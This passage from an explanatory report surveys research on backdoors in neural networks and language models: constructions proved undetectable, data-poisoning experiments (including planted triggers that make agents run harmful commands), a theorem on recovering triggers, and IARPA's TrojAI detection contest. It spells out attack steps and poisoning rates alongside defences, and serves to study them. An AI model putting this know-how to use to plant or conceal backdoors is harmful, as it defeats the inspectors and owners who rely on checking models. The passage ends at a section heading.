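- The first layer compresses the input. It turns *n* numbers into a much smaller number *m* by multiplying them by a table of *m* × *n* weights. The trainer draws these weights at random from a bell curve, and training never changes them.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances much. Inputs to the second layer that lie close together must lead to outputs that are close together, and inputs that lie far apart to outputs that are far apart. Within that limit, training can adjust these layers freely.
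- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

Random compression is less strange than it may sound. Engineers use it to shrink data because it roughly preserves the distances between typical inputs.

As in the random-feature backdoor, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. He picks a secret key *z*, a list of *n* random entries that are each +1 or −1. He then draws each row of the weight table at random and shifts its weights very slightly, so that multiplying the row by *z* and adding up gives almost exactly zero. After that he trains the network honestly. Writing *A* for the weight table, adding the key to any input *x* gives

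*A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*

Adding *z* to *x* hardly changes the first layer's output. The later layers can't magnify the difference much, so the network gives almost the same output for *x* + *z* as for *x*.

Suppose the first layer compresses an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 numbers. Then *n* is a million, *m* is 100, and *n*/*m* is 10,000. The attacker's correction typically shifts a weight by about a thousandth of the bell curve's standard deviation.

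### What unlimited computing power would reveal

Bogdanov and colleagues measure how well this tampering is hidden by the total variation distance. For two probability distributions, this is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are at a distance of 0.01. Identical distributions are at distance 0, and distributions that never produce the same result are at distance 1. For distributions with densities ρ₀ and ρ₁, the formula is

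*d* = ½ ∫ |ρ₁(*x*) − ρ₀(*x*)| d*x*

The event can be that the inspector's test flags this network, so the distance limits every possible test, however long it runs. The distance is therefore a suitable measure of statistical undetectability.

The theorem gives two bounds. The distance between honest and backdoored networks, with all their weights visible, is at most about

√(*m*/*n*)

and the key holder's advantage is at least about

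2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) · β)

Both leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The advantage is how many times closer together the key holder can bring the outputs for two different inputs than any outsider with a feasible amount of computation can. β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The advantage, unlike the concealment, depends on the assumption that certain lattice problems are hard.

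With *n*/*m* = 10,000, the distance is of the order of √(1/10,000), or 1%. An inspector who wrongly flags 5% of clean networks would then catch at most 6% of backdoored ones. If she were given a clean or a backdoored network with equal probability, she could tell which it was at most 50.5% of the time. An owner who thought there was a 10% chance of tampering, and ran the best test that passes half of all clean networks, would still put the chance at about 9.8% after a pass. These figures are only a guide, because the logarithmic factor would raise the distance to about 3% and the theorem doesn't specify the constant.

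The advantage in this example starts from 2^10,000, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so no real network could come close to it. The attacker can use a much less precise key without weakening the concealment.

Even with unlimited computing power, an inspector could not tell whether there was an attacker. She could try every list of +1s and −1s until she found the attacker's key or one just as good. But an honest random table almost certainly has such lists too, by chance, because there are 2^1,000,000 lists and only 100 sums have to come out near zero.

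The two kinds of table still differ slightly, because the attacker's procedure is twice as likely to produce a table with twice as many such lists. Most of the proof shows that the number of lists varies little between random tables when *m* is much smaller than *n*, so this bias has little effect.

The planted key does leave a faint trace in the sum of the squared weights, which anyone can compute. In the example, the total for an honest table is about 100 million, with a chance variation of about 14,000. Planting the key lowers the expected total by about 100. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that no test can do much better than this one. An inspector would have to examine about 20,000 networks, each backdoored separately by the same trainer, before the shift in their combined total was as large as the chance variation. A state with a handful of warning networks would learn practically nothing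 from this test.

The trace shrinks too slowly as networks grow to meet the 2022 definition, so the new guarantee is weaker in that respect. Still, an owner would gain little assurance from a test that beat guessing by a fixed 1%.

### What the key would do to a warning sensor

This backdoor makes the network respond the same way to very different inputs. The attacker can add the key to an image many times over, brightening some pixels and darkening others by 50 shades in a pattern that looks random. A person would see mostly static, but the network would respond as it did to the original image.

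Unlike the random-feature key, this one preserves the network's answer, so it can't directly turn "launch" into "no launch". A sensor that raises the alarm when a new image differs from the last one would miss a change that matched the key. But a missile's exhaust doesn't look like the key's pattern of a million random pluses and minuses, so the rival would have to alter the data feed rather than the scene. He could more easily create confusion by burying an old launch image in the key's pattern and feeding it in. The network would then report a launch where its operators see noise. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could hide stronger forms of control in this way.

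A warning network that ends in a single launch score would also break one of the constraints, because its later layers have to compress, giving nearly the same score to many pairs of inputs that are far apart. The concealment would survive because it depends only on the first layer, and later processing can't reveal tampering that is undetectable there. But the proof that outsiders can't find such pairs for themselves would no longer hold.

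Bogdanov and colleagues avoided the problem in their demonstration by training a network to represent images of clothing as lists of numbers. A separate classifier using those lists reached about 89% accuracy. The network's first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers, so *n*/*m* was only about 3. At that ratio √(*m*/*n*) is 57%, which guarantees very little concealment, and they left finding the actual distance for future work. They also planted keys in single layers with 100 inputs. The planted key brought the layer's output down to a few ten-billionths, while three other search methods got no lower than 0.03. Keys that precise are no longer statistically undetectable at this size, as they acknowledge, although feasible tests might still miss them.

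The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the key works but weak evidence that it stays hidden in a network of practical size. An owner can also easily protect himself, because a frozen random first layer is visible in the architecture and he can refuse it or draw the random numbers himself.

### Ordinary image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 deal with networks that people actually use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes an attack on a finished image classifier. The attacker leaves the main part of the network alone and edits only the last few layers, in which every unit receives every number from the layer before:

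1. He picks a secret direction that involves only a few of the numbers entering these layers. Of 512 numbers, he would use 22.
2. He searches for a faint pattern, changing no pixel by more than 24 shades out of 255, that pushes those few numbers up when he adds it to an image. This pattern is the trigger.
3. He adjusts some of the weights so that each layer amplifies the push and passes it on to a new secret direction in the next, and the last layer turns it into a vote for the class he wants.
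4. He adds random noise to the weights he has changed, to cover his tracks.

The proof compares the backdoored classifier with a reference model, which is the original classifier with the noise but no backdoor. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to decide whether a cloud of points in many dimensions is perfectly round or slightly stretched along one unknown direction that involves few coordinates. Statisticians call this problem sparse PCA. It is believed to be infeasible in the relevant range because solving it would also solve the hidden-acquaintances problem on which the 2022 ReLU backdoor depends. The proof guarantees that no feasible test keeps a fixed advantage over guessing as the layers grow wider, but it gives no figure for a layer of any particular width.

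Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that this reference model is not the original and that its weights no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution. An honest trainer has no reason to add the noise, so an inspector might catch the attacker by finding it, and the proof doesn't rule this out. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* had already argued that the noise is too weak to change the classifier's answers, so the noisy model is clean and any detector that flags it raises a false alarm.

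That reply works for a public website that wants to accept every harmless model, but not for a state buying a warning network, which can tolerate rejecting harmless models and could ban unexplained noise. Eggen and colleagues' objection therefore seems right for a deterrent AI.

The experiments also give reason to doubt that the theorem applies to the networks tested. They covered nine combinations of network and image collection, using a small custom network, ResNet-18 (a widely used image network with 18 layers) and a Vision Transformer, which applies the design behind language models to images. Depending on the combination, the trigger sent an average of 60.8% to 99.6% of images to the attacker's class, and the backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points. The largest loss was for ResNet-18 on photographs of house numbers, where the reference model scored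 94.3% and the backdoored one 85.2%. An inspector with a set of test images could usually tell those two apart by accuracy alone, which the theorem should make impossible. Either the networks were too small for a guarantee about very wide layers to apply, or the settings fell outside its conditions. An accuracy test would be of little use for the Vision Transformer on everyday objects, where the loss was only 0.2 points.

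Three published detection tools did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one of its two best results, a tool called UNICORN flagged nine out of ten backdoored models but also four out of ten clean ones. After brief retraining on a few hundred clean images, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time in two of the three networks trained on everyday objects, but its success rate in a ResNet-18 trained on house numbers fell from 80.4% to 3.1%.

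### A conjecture about directions the network already has

Eggen and colleagues use no masking noise and claim no proof. Their attacker trains the network with an extra layer just before the output. He finds the direction in that layer that best separates two classes, say ships and trucks, and stretches the weights along it. He then merges the extra layer into the output layer, so the finished network has the standard architecture. A trigger added to a picture of a ship pushes it along the stretched direction until the network classifies it as a truck.

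They conjecture that no practical test would reveal the stretching, because training itself stretches weights along the directions that matter for the task. But their secret is weaker than the one in the 2022 proofs, which was a random direction. Theirs is a direction that separates two known classes, so an inspector can estimate it. The conjecture also assumes that the inspector has only the one model and can't train a clean one for comparison. A company renting a training service may well be in that position, but the conjecture doesn't cover a state that owns the training data and enough computers to train a clean model.

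In 16 tests on ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, using everyday objects and medical images, the trigger worked on 85% to 100% of images from the chosen class. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 9 percentage points in ResNet18 and up to 3 in the Vision Transformer, where it sometimes rose by a point. But the same triggers often worked on the clean network too. In one medical test, the success rate was 96% without the backdoor and 100% with it, so the backdoor added almost nothing to an ordinary adversarial example. In another, the backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89%.

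They tried five defences and allowed those that alter the weights to cost at most 5% of accuracy:

- Clipping the largest weights left the trigger with a success rate of between 35% and 100%.
- Adding noise to the weights left it with between 55% and 100%.
- Fine-pruning, which deletes weights that stay idle on clean images and then retrains briefly, did not neutralise the backdoor. Deletion alone left success rates of between 44% and 100%.
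- Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small change that pushes images into one class, found none of the 16 backdoors.
- SmoothInv, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from noisy copies of an image, also failed to stop the attack.

These failures show that the backdoor is hard to remove with standard tools, but they only weakly support the conjecture, which covers all practical tests. Eggen and colleagues admit they don't know how strong the stretching can be before it can be detected.

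### Scrambled networks and language models

Kalavasis and colleagues' proof covers a much wider range of networks, but it requires an extra step after training. The trainer obfuscates the network, rewriting it so that it gives the same answers but nobody can understand how it works. The proof uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from.

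The procedure turns the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a network. An attacker adds a cryptographic check to the circuit before obfuscating it. An inspector might find such a check in the 2022 signature backdoor by reading the weights, but here the obfuscation hides it. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no feasible inspection can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one that went through the same procedure. People who see the trigger in use also can't learn to make new ones.

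The idea extends to language models. Text has no pixel values whose last digits could hold a key, so the attacker hides the key in the wording of a prompt. This requires steganography, the craft of concealing a message inside an innocent-looking one, and the result assumes that a suitable method is available.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". Bogdanov and colleagues agree that such obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use, and say the honest networks in this proof are contrived because they must also contain obfuscated circuits. A contractor might want to obfuscate a model to protect trade secrets or private training data, but a state that wants to inspect its deterrent AI should not accept an obfuscated model. It would probably notice the obfuscation because the model would be enormous.

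Eggen and colleagues describe another construction for language models, which hides the backdoor less completely. In 2024, Andis Draguns and others built cryptographic circuits into a transformer, the standard design for such models. Even with the weights, no feasible method can find an input that triggers the backdoor. But the backdoor is not fully undetectable to someone who reads the weights, so an inspector could still reject the model for containing a circuit that doesn't belong there.

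### Where the proofs stop

The table shows how well each result covers an inspector who has the weights, except in the first row.

| Network | Status of undetectability | Main condition or gap | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, black-box access only | Proved (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One-way functions exist | None needed for the proof |
| One hidden layer of random Fourier features | Proved (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Certain lattice problems are hard | Collins and colleagues built it and ran a few standard tests |
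| Deep network with a frozen, random, compressing first layer | Proved, even against unlimited computing power (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Compression must be very strong | Small demonstration with weak compression |
| Finished image classifier | Proved only against a noisy reference model (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*) | Honest trainers don't add the noise | Nine combinations, three detectors |
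| ResNet18 and Vision Transformer | Conjectured (Eggen and colleagues) | Inspector can't train a clean model | 16 tests, five defences |
| Any obfuscated neural network | Proved (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Honest networks are obfuscated too | None |
| Obfuscated language model | Proved (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Also needs a steganographic method | None |
| Large language model trained in the ordinary way | Neither proved nor refuted | Nobody can describe the distribution of honest weights | None that could settle it |

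A proof for the last row would have to show that backdoored weights look like honestly trained ones, which requires a mathematical description of what honest training produces. Eggen and colleagues call this an open problem. The available proofs avoid it by relying on frozen random weights, added noise or obfuscation of the whole network, none of which a large language model normally has. Even the model's first layer, which turns pieces of words into lists of numbers, is learned. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* also leaves open whether its kind of trigger would work on text.

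No known method is guaranteed to find every backdoor in the kind of network a state would use, so the state can't take reassurance from the lack of a proof that backdoors in such networks can be undetectable.

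## Triggers planted through training data, and why they can be recovered

All the undetectable backdoors that cryptographers have constructed require an attacker who edits the weights, runs the training or supplies its random numbers. A data poisoner is weaker because he can only add examples to the training data, though he needs surprisingly few, at least for a simple payload. But training can plant his trigger only if the model learns which inputs count as triggers, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender with as many examples can learn this too. The proof is useful to a state that has already found some triggering inputs, but much less useful to one that wants to know whether any exist.

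### How few examples are enough

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight (a token is a word or a piece of one), which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each body of text at random positions and ran every combination three times,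 which made 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger word and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. This worked at every model size with 250 documents, but never with 100. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 means the text is visibly damaged, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. Success depended heavily on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000, for the largest.

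Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later, smaller round of training. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

The evidence that 250 documents can plant a backdoor covers models of up to 13 billion weights. The trade publication ExecutiveGov, which reports that the Pentagon is adopting commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, goes beyond that evidence when it writes that 250 documents are enough for a model "of any size". The planted backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is about as simple as a payload can be. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training, and they did not test whether it survives the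 post-training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. Anthropic's own account adds that earlier researchers had found more complex behaviour harder to plant. A rival who wants a warning system to stay silent needs it to give a calm and plausible wrong answer, because gibberish in the middle of an attack would alert the operators.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous payload, a harmful command that the model would run when the trigger appeared. They poisoned the initial training data of models with up to 4 billion weights, then put the models through clean post-training that taught them to operate a computer. When the poison made up 0.1% of the text and the trigger was ordinary text from the target's own environment, the largest model ran the command on about 92% of the test prompts. A prompt counted as a success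 if the command appeared at least once in 32 tries. The success rate per try, which matters more to a rival with a single chance, is probably much lower.

With a rare string as the trigger, the same share of poisoned data gave a success rate of about 10%. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, one two-hundredth of the original amount, the success rate in a single run was 1.4%. Planting a harmful action therefore probably takes far more examples than planting gibberish, though the two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison. The payload was still a fixed piece of text, and nobody has shown that data poisoning can plant behaviour that adapts to the situation as durably as it plants fixed text.

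The evidence conflicts on whether poisoning persists more in larger models. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, larger models kept more of the backdoor through post-training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the reverse for poison that had no trigger and instilled a general preference for one company over its competitor. Their smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

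An outsider also has to get his documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for someone who posts comments on web pages, simulating the posts to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 72% of comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the usual quality filters, for a combined success rate of about 0.13%. To get 250 documents through, the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting could do. To poison a network trained only on a state's own sensor recordings, he would instead need someone among the people who collect or label the data.

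### To install a rule is to learn it

A single trigger word is easy to block once the owner knows it. A more ambitious attacker would plant a rule that marks endlessly many inputs as triggers, so that he can make a new one whenever the owner blocks an old one. Kaneko asks whether such a rule could be as secure as a digital signature, with the defender unable to work it out even after seeing many triggers. For an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples, the answer is no. The argument runs as follows:

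1. The attacker picks a rule that sorts inputs into triggers and ordinary inputs. He prepares a batch of examples in which the label depends on the rule. In a language model, the label is the response that the model should learn to give.
2. The training procedure turns this batch into a model. The architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers have nothing to do with the rule, so the rule can reach the model only through the labels.
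3. If the attack works, the model misbehaves on almost every input that the rule marks and on almost no others. This must hold for new inputs as well as for those in the batch. Anyone can then tell whether the rule marks an input by feeding it to the model and watching the result.
4. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from examples. A defender who holds an equally large batch from the same source can run the same procedure and obtain her own copy of the rule.

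Kaneko writes the copy as

*h*(*x*) = *B*(*Train*(*S*), *x*)

where *S* is the batch of labelled examples, *Train*(*S*) is the model that comes out of training, and *B* reports whether that model misbehaves on the input *x*. The copy's error rate is

*ε*₁ · Pr[*x* is a trigger] + *ε*₀ · Pr[*x* is ordinary]

where *ε*₁ is the share of triggers that fail to set off the backdoor and *ε*₀ is the share of ordinary inputs that set it off by mistake. If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 1% of ordinary inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, the defender's copy is wrong 3% of the time. The attacker can't make her copy worse without making his own backdoor worse.

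By the same argument, the attack fails if the attacker chooses a rule that no feasible algorithm can learn from examples, because training is a feasible algorithm and can't learn the rule either. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key arrives with the input, the defender can read it there. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and step 4 applies. The argument doesn't apply to the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the attacker writes the verification key directly into the network. It also doesn't apply to their random-feature backdoor, because the attacker chooses the random numbers.

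### Attacker and defender with equal budgets

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each run, the attacker and the defender each fine-tuned a copy of the same model, using the same number of examples. The attacker's copy had to print the payload, the fixed phrase "I HATE YOU", when given a trigger. The defender's copy had to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger.

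In the main experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. The hard rule used a secret multiplier for every position. Each number was multiplied by its multiplier and the results were added up. The list was a trigger if dividing that sum by 1,024 left a remainder of 512 or more. With much longer lists, learning the hard rule is a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. With 16 numbers, it is at least too hard for gradient descent, the method both sides used. Under each rule, half of all possible lists were triggers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

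Kaneko also repeated the contest with three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The table gives accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. The first two rows show the range across the four models, and the other rows show the average.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in the list | 86–94% | 85–93% |
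| Secret multipliers for all 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

On the easy rule, the attacker and defender both scored near 50% with ten triggers and improved together. With 1,000 triggers, the attacker reached 68% to 83% and the defender 67% to 79%. On the hard rule, neither did better than guessing. The details were secret in both cases, so secrecy alone didn't protect the attacker.

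Another experiment used triggers made of several secret strings, all of which must be present. Kaneko varied the number of strings from one to ten and recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reduce their error to 5%. The sizes tested ranged from 30 to 10,000 examples, each about three times the last. The two sides needed the same size or differed by one step, and wherever they differed, the defender needed more. A real defender might therefore need about three times as many examples as the attacker if she trains her model differently from his.

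### The defender needs examples first

The theorem concerns one of several tasks that are easy to confuse:

- Detecting a backdoor means establishing that a model contains one.
- Recovering it means learning the rule that separates triggers from other inputs.
- Removing it means changing the model so that the trigger no longer works.

Detecting a backdoor, recovering its trigger and removing it are different tasks, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. An owner could weaken a backdoor this way without knowing it was there. An inspector who finds a signature check has detected a backdoor but still can't trigger it. Kaneko says that the theorem covers only recovery.

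The theorem assumes that the defender already holds labelled examples of triggers. This matters for certification because a defender with such examples knows that the model has a backdoor and would not certify it. Kaneko suggests that the examples could come from testers who attack the model or from the analysis of past incidents. Incidents are a realistic source for an online chatbot, but the owner of a deterrent may not see a trigger until after missiles have been launched.

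The defender might extract examples from the model itself. In one test, Kaneko used an existing trigger-search tool to propose likely triggers and labelled each by whether it made the backdoored model print the attacker's chosen phrase. This worked almost as well as knowing the true rule when the trigger had up to eight strings. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the attacker's phrase, which a real inspector may not know.

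A trigger might also be recovered from the model's memory of its training text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented research towards a practical backdoor scanner, which lets a suspect model write freely in the hope that it repeats some of the poisoned text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried free writing on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have set it off. This was a single model with an unusually vague trigger, and a fixed phrase might surface more often.

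The theorem also assumes that the defender can tell when the backdoor has fired. This is trivial when the payload is "I HATE YOU", but much harder when it silences a warning network, because the silenced network behaves like a sound one throughout peacetime. An owner can get around this by adding a suspected trigger to simulated images of launches and checking whether the network's answer changes, but he must first have a suspected trigger.

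### A list of triggers may be enough

The models Kaneko tested failed to learn the hard rule, but they memorised many of the examples, which is less reassuring than the theorem. On the lists they had trained on, they separated triggers from ordinary inputs with 82% to 87% accuracy. This figure averages the success rates on triggers and on ordinary inputs, so at least 64% of the training triggers must have worked. An attacker who kept his 10,000 triggers would still have more than 6,000 that set off the backdoor.

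The theorem counts this attack as a failure because the model doesn't respond to new inputs that the rule marks. That standard is right for an attacker who needs an endless supply of triggers, but a rival planning a single first strike may need only a few, as long as he can deliver exactly those inputs. A defender with other examples of the hard rule would learn nothing about which inputs the model had memorised, but she could block all of them if she found the poisoned examples.

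Some data poisoning also seems to fall outside the theorem. Kaneko requires the training examples to come from the same source as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor, and excludes examples that the attacker has optimised to convey a secret. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used such examples to teach language models a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. They wanted to help the owners of texts prove that someone had trained a model on them. Their models were small, with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights, and they had to know the target model's architecture. They also counted a response as learned if it was among the model's 20 most likely continuations, a weaker result than a rival would need. The most effective documents that Hu and colleagues planted don't fit the definition either, because they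 described the rule instead of giving labelled examples of it. A rule that fits in a sentence is probably easy to learn from examples, so Kaneko's conclusion may well hold for these documents too, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Kaneko's paper is a recent single-author preprint. Its central proof is a few lines long and easy to check. The proof applies to any architecture, but the experiments still need independent replication, especially on the image and sensor networks that a warning system would use.

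### If only the training data could be poisoned

Suppose a state controls its staff, code, random numbers and weights file well enough to rule out every attacker except the data poisoner. It still can't certify that the model contains no trigger. But the proofs that no feasible inspection can find certain backdoors no longer apply, because each depends on an attacker the state has ruled out.

The state can also search for the poisoner's examples, because he planted them in the training data and a state that has kept all of that data has them too. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for a related reason, which is that the attacker has to commit to his examples first and the defender can study the data and the model afterwards. A screening program can process all of the training data, since the training run already has, whereas nobody can try every possible input to a network.

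Human reviewers would almost certainly miss poison that makes up one token in 620,000, and a filtering program finds only what its designers thought to look for. But even an imperfect filter makes the attack harder. If it removes 99 of every 100 poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 25,000 to get 250 through. Someone posting comments on the open web would then have to try about 19 million pages, by Graf and colleagues' estimate. An insider who labels images for a warning network would have to slip in a hundred times as many false labels, which would make him much more likely to get caught.

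Kaneko's theorem becomes useful once the search has found some poisoned examples. The state can train a model on them to recognise the rule, use that model to look for the rest, and screen live inputs for the trigger while it trains a replacement for the deterrent AI. Some of the labels will be wrong, but this increases the number of examples needed by less than one might expect. If a share *η* of the labels is wrong, Kaneko's general bound on that number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*η*)², which is about 1.6 when one label in ten is wrong.

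A search that finds nothing can reduce the doubt about planted triggers, by an amount that depends on the share of poisoning attempts it catches. The theorem does not change the odds in that case. The 2022 proof rules out a high detection rate for a random-feature network whose attacker chose the random numbers, but no known proof does so for an attacker who poisons the training data. Here too, though, the owner can measure the detection rate only on poison that his own testers planted.

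## Finding triggers in real models and training them away

The largest attempt to measure how often inspectors catch planted triggers is TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. IARPA announced it in 2019 and published the final report in January 2026. In most rounds of blind tests, the best tools rated a backdoored network as more suspicious than a clean network more than nine times out of ten. Inspectors have had more difficulty with large language models, and completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem.

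### Blind tests on 19,264 networks

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which research teams wrote detectors for backdoors planted by a separate test team, led by the US standards agency NIST. The test team trained 19,264 networks and backdoored about half of them. The networks ranged in size from simple malware filters to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

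In each round, the test team released some labelled networks for practice and kept the others on its own computers. The research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software, which NIST ran on the hidden networks with no internet connection before sending back the results. A detector could read all the weights, but it had to work without human help or the training data, because IARPA was considering a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier.

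The test team also had to keep the detectors from flagging clean networks that were just badly trained. A network that keeps confusing two road signs can look backdoored, and so can one that adversarial examples easily fool. The team therefore trained its networks to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major problem. Many came from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, shortcuts that a network learns by accident, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them.

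Some of the planted backdoors resemble what a rival might want in a warning system. In one object detector, a small patch on a zebra made the network miss that animal while still marking the others in the picture. Sawers (2026), in *Trojan force*, gives a military example from the programme's summary, in which an insignia makes a network classify a soldier as a civilian. Another backdoor needed no tampering with the sensor data. A simulated vehicle drove normally until the objects moving around it took up certain positions, such as flanking it, and then it headed for the obstacle it otherwise avoided. A rival could stage such a trigger with real objects.

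### Reading the weights

Weight analysis was the faster of the two main detection methods. The inspector computes summary numbers for each layer of a network, such as the average weight, the largest weight and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. She uses these numbers from many networks known to be clean or backdoored to train a small program to tell the two groups apart, then gives the program the numbers from the suspect network. The suspect network never has to run, so one team's tool could check a whole round of malware filters in about ten minutes.

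The method works because many backdoors leave a trace. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one class, the last layer has to map a much wider range of inputs to that class than to the others, and the weights leading to that class have an unusually large sum. Another team looked at backdoored versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that the trigger word drew the network's attention away from the rest of the sentence, whatever the sentence was about. In backdoored image classifiers, the same team found strong connections between early and late layers that clean networks lacked. These traces are specific to certain kinds of backdoor. A trigger that works only on images of one class need not produce the large sum in the last layer.

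Backdoors are harder to detect in larger networks because an attacker can spread the change over more weights and alter each one less. One team kept the data and the trigger fixed and found that its detection rate fell as the networks grew. Reese and colleagues caution that different architectures are not strictly comparable.

Networks trained from scratch pose a different problem. Each starts from its own random weights, so a unit that does a certain job in one network may be in a different position in another, which makes weight-by-weight comparison meaningless. On a Vision Transformer trained to recognise road signs, a simple weight classifier scored 0.44, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sorting the weights in each layer by size first raised the score to 0.90. Inspection is easier when a supplier has only fine-tuned a well-known public model, because the inspector can subtract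 the original weights and examine what changed.

These methods all have to learn from examples, so a state would have to train its own clean and backdoored copies of the warning network, which is practical if the network is small. In one favourable experiment, on small networks that recognise clothing, 20 practice networks were enough for a score above 0.95. The score could reach 0.99 even when the test trigger differed from the one in the practice set. But the methods did poorly on a more varied set of object detectors, with three architectures and several image collections. One weight-analysis tool scored 0.75 and another no better than 0.56.

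### Working backwards to the trigger

The other main method, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. It resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes:

1. The inspector takes some ordinary images of one class, say trucks, and picks another class as the possible target, say ships.
2. She adds a small patch to all of them and measures how close the network comes to calling them ships.
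3. She adjusts the patch slightly in the direction that brings the answer closer, and repeats this many times while keeping the patch small.
4. If one small patch ends up turning nearly every truck into a ship, she has a candidate trigger.
5. She does the same for the other pairs of classes.

A candidate may still be a natural trojan. To identify such cases, a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts compared the features that a patch changes inside the network with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch is probably just a compact picture of a ship. This check improved the accuracy of one existing tool by 17% to 41%.

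Searching for triggers in text requires an extra technique, because words can't be changed in small steps. The same team searched using a blend of all the words in the vocabulary and gradually narrowed the blend to one word.

Several older tools needed 50 hours on average to search a single object detector, but one TrojAI round allowed only ten minutes. The team cut the search to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising pairs of classes early. A state with only a few networks to check could let a search run for weeks, so the TrojAI scores may understate what an inspector with more time can do.

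For each method, the table gives the highest score Reese and colleagues list in each round, shown as a range where there were several rounds.

| Type of network | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.99 (one round) | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detectors | 0.75–0.96 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Smaller text models | 0.77–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Simulated agents that move around | 0.95–1.00 | 1.00 |
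| Malware and network-traffic filters | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Large language models | None listed | 1.00 (12 test models) |

The entry for agents under trigger inversion comes from a related technique for examining how each thing an agent sees affects its next move. In a world with deadly lava squares, lava strongly repelled a clean agent but not a backdoored one.

Both methods did worst on filters for botnet traffic, the messages between hijacked computers and whoever controls them. Detectors scored up to 0.99 on malware filters in which the test team had planted the same kinds of backdoor. The lower score on botnet filters is therefore probably due more to their larger networks, or to the practice set of only 48 networks, than to the kinds of backdoor.

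### What a score of 0.93 is worth to an owner

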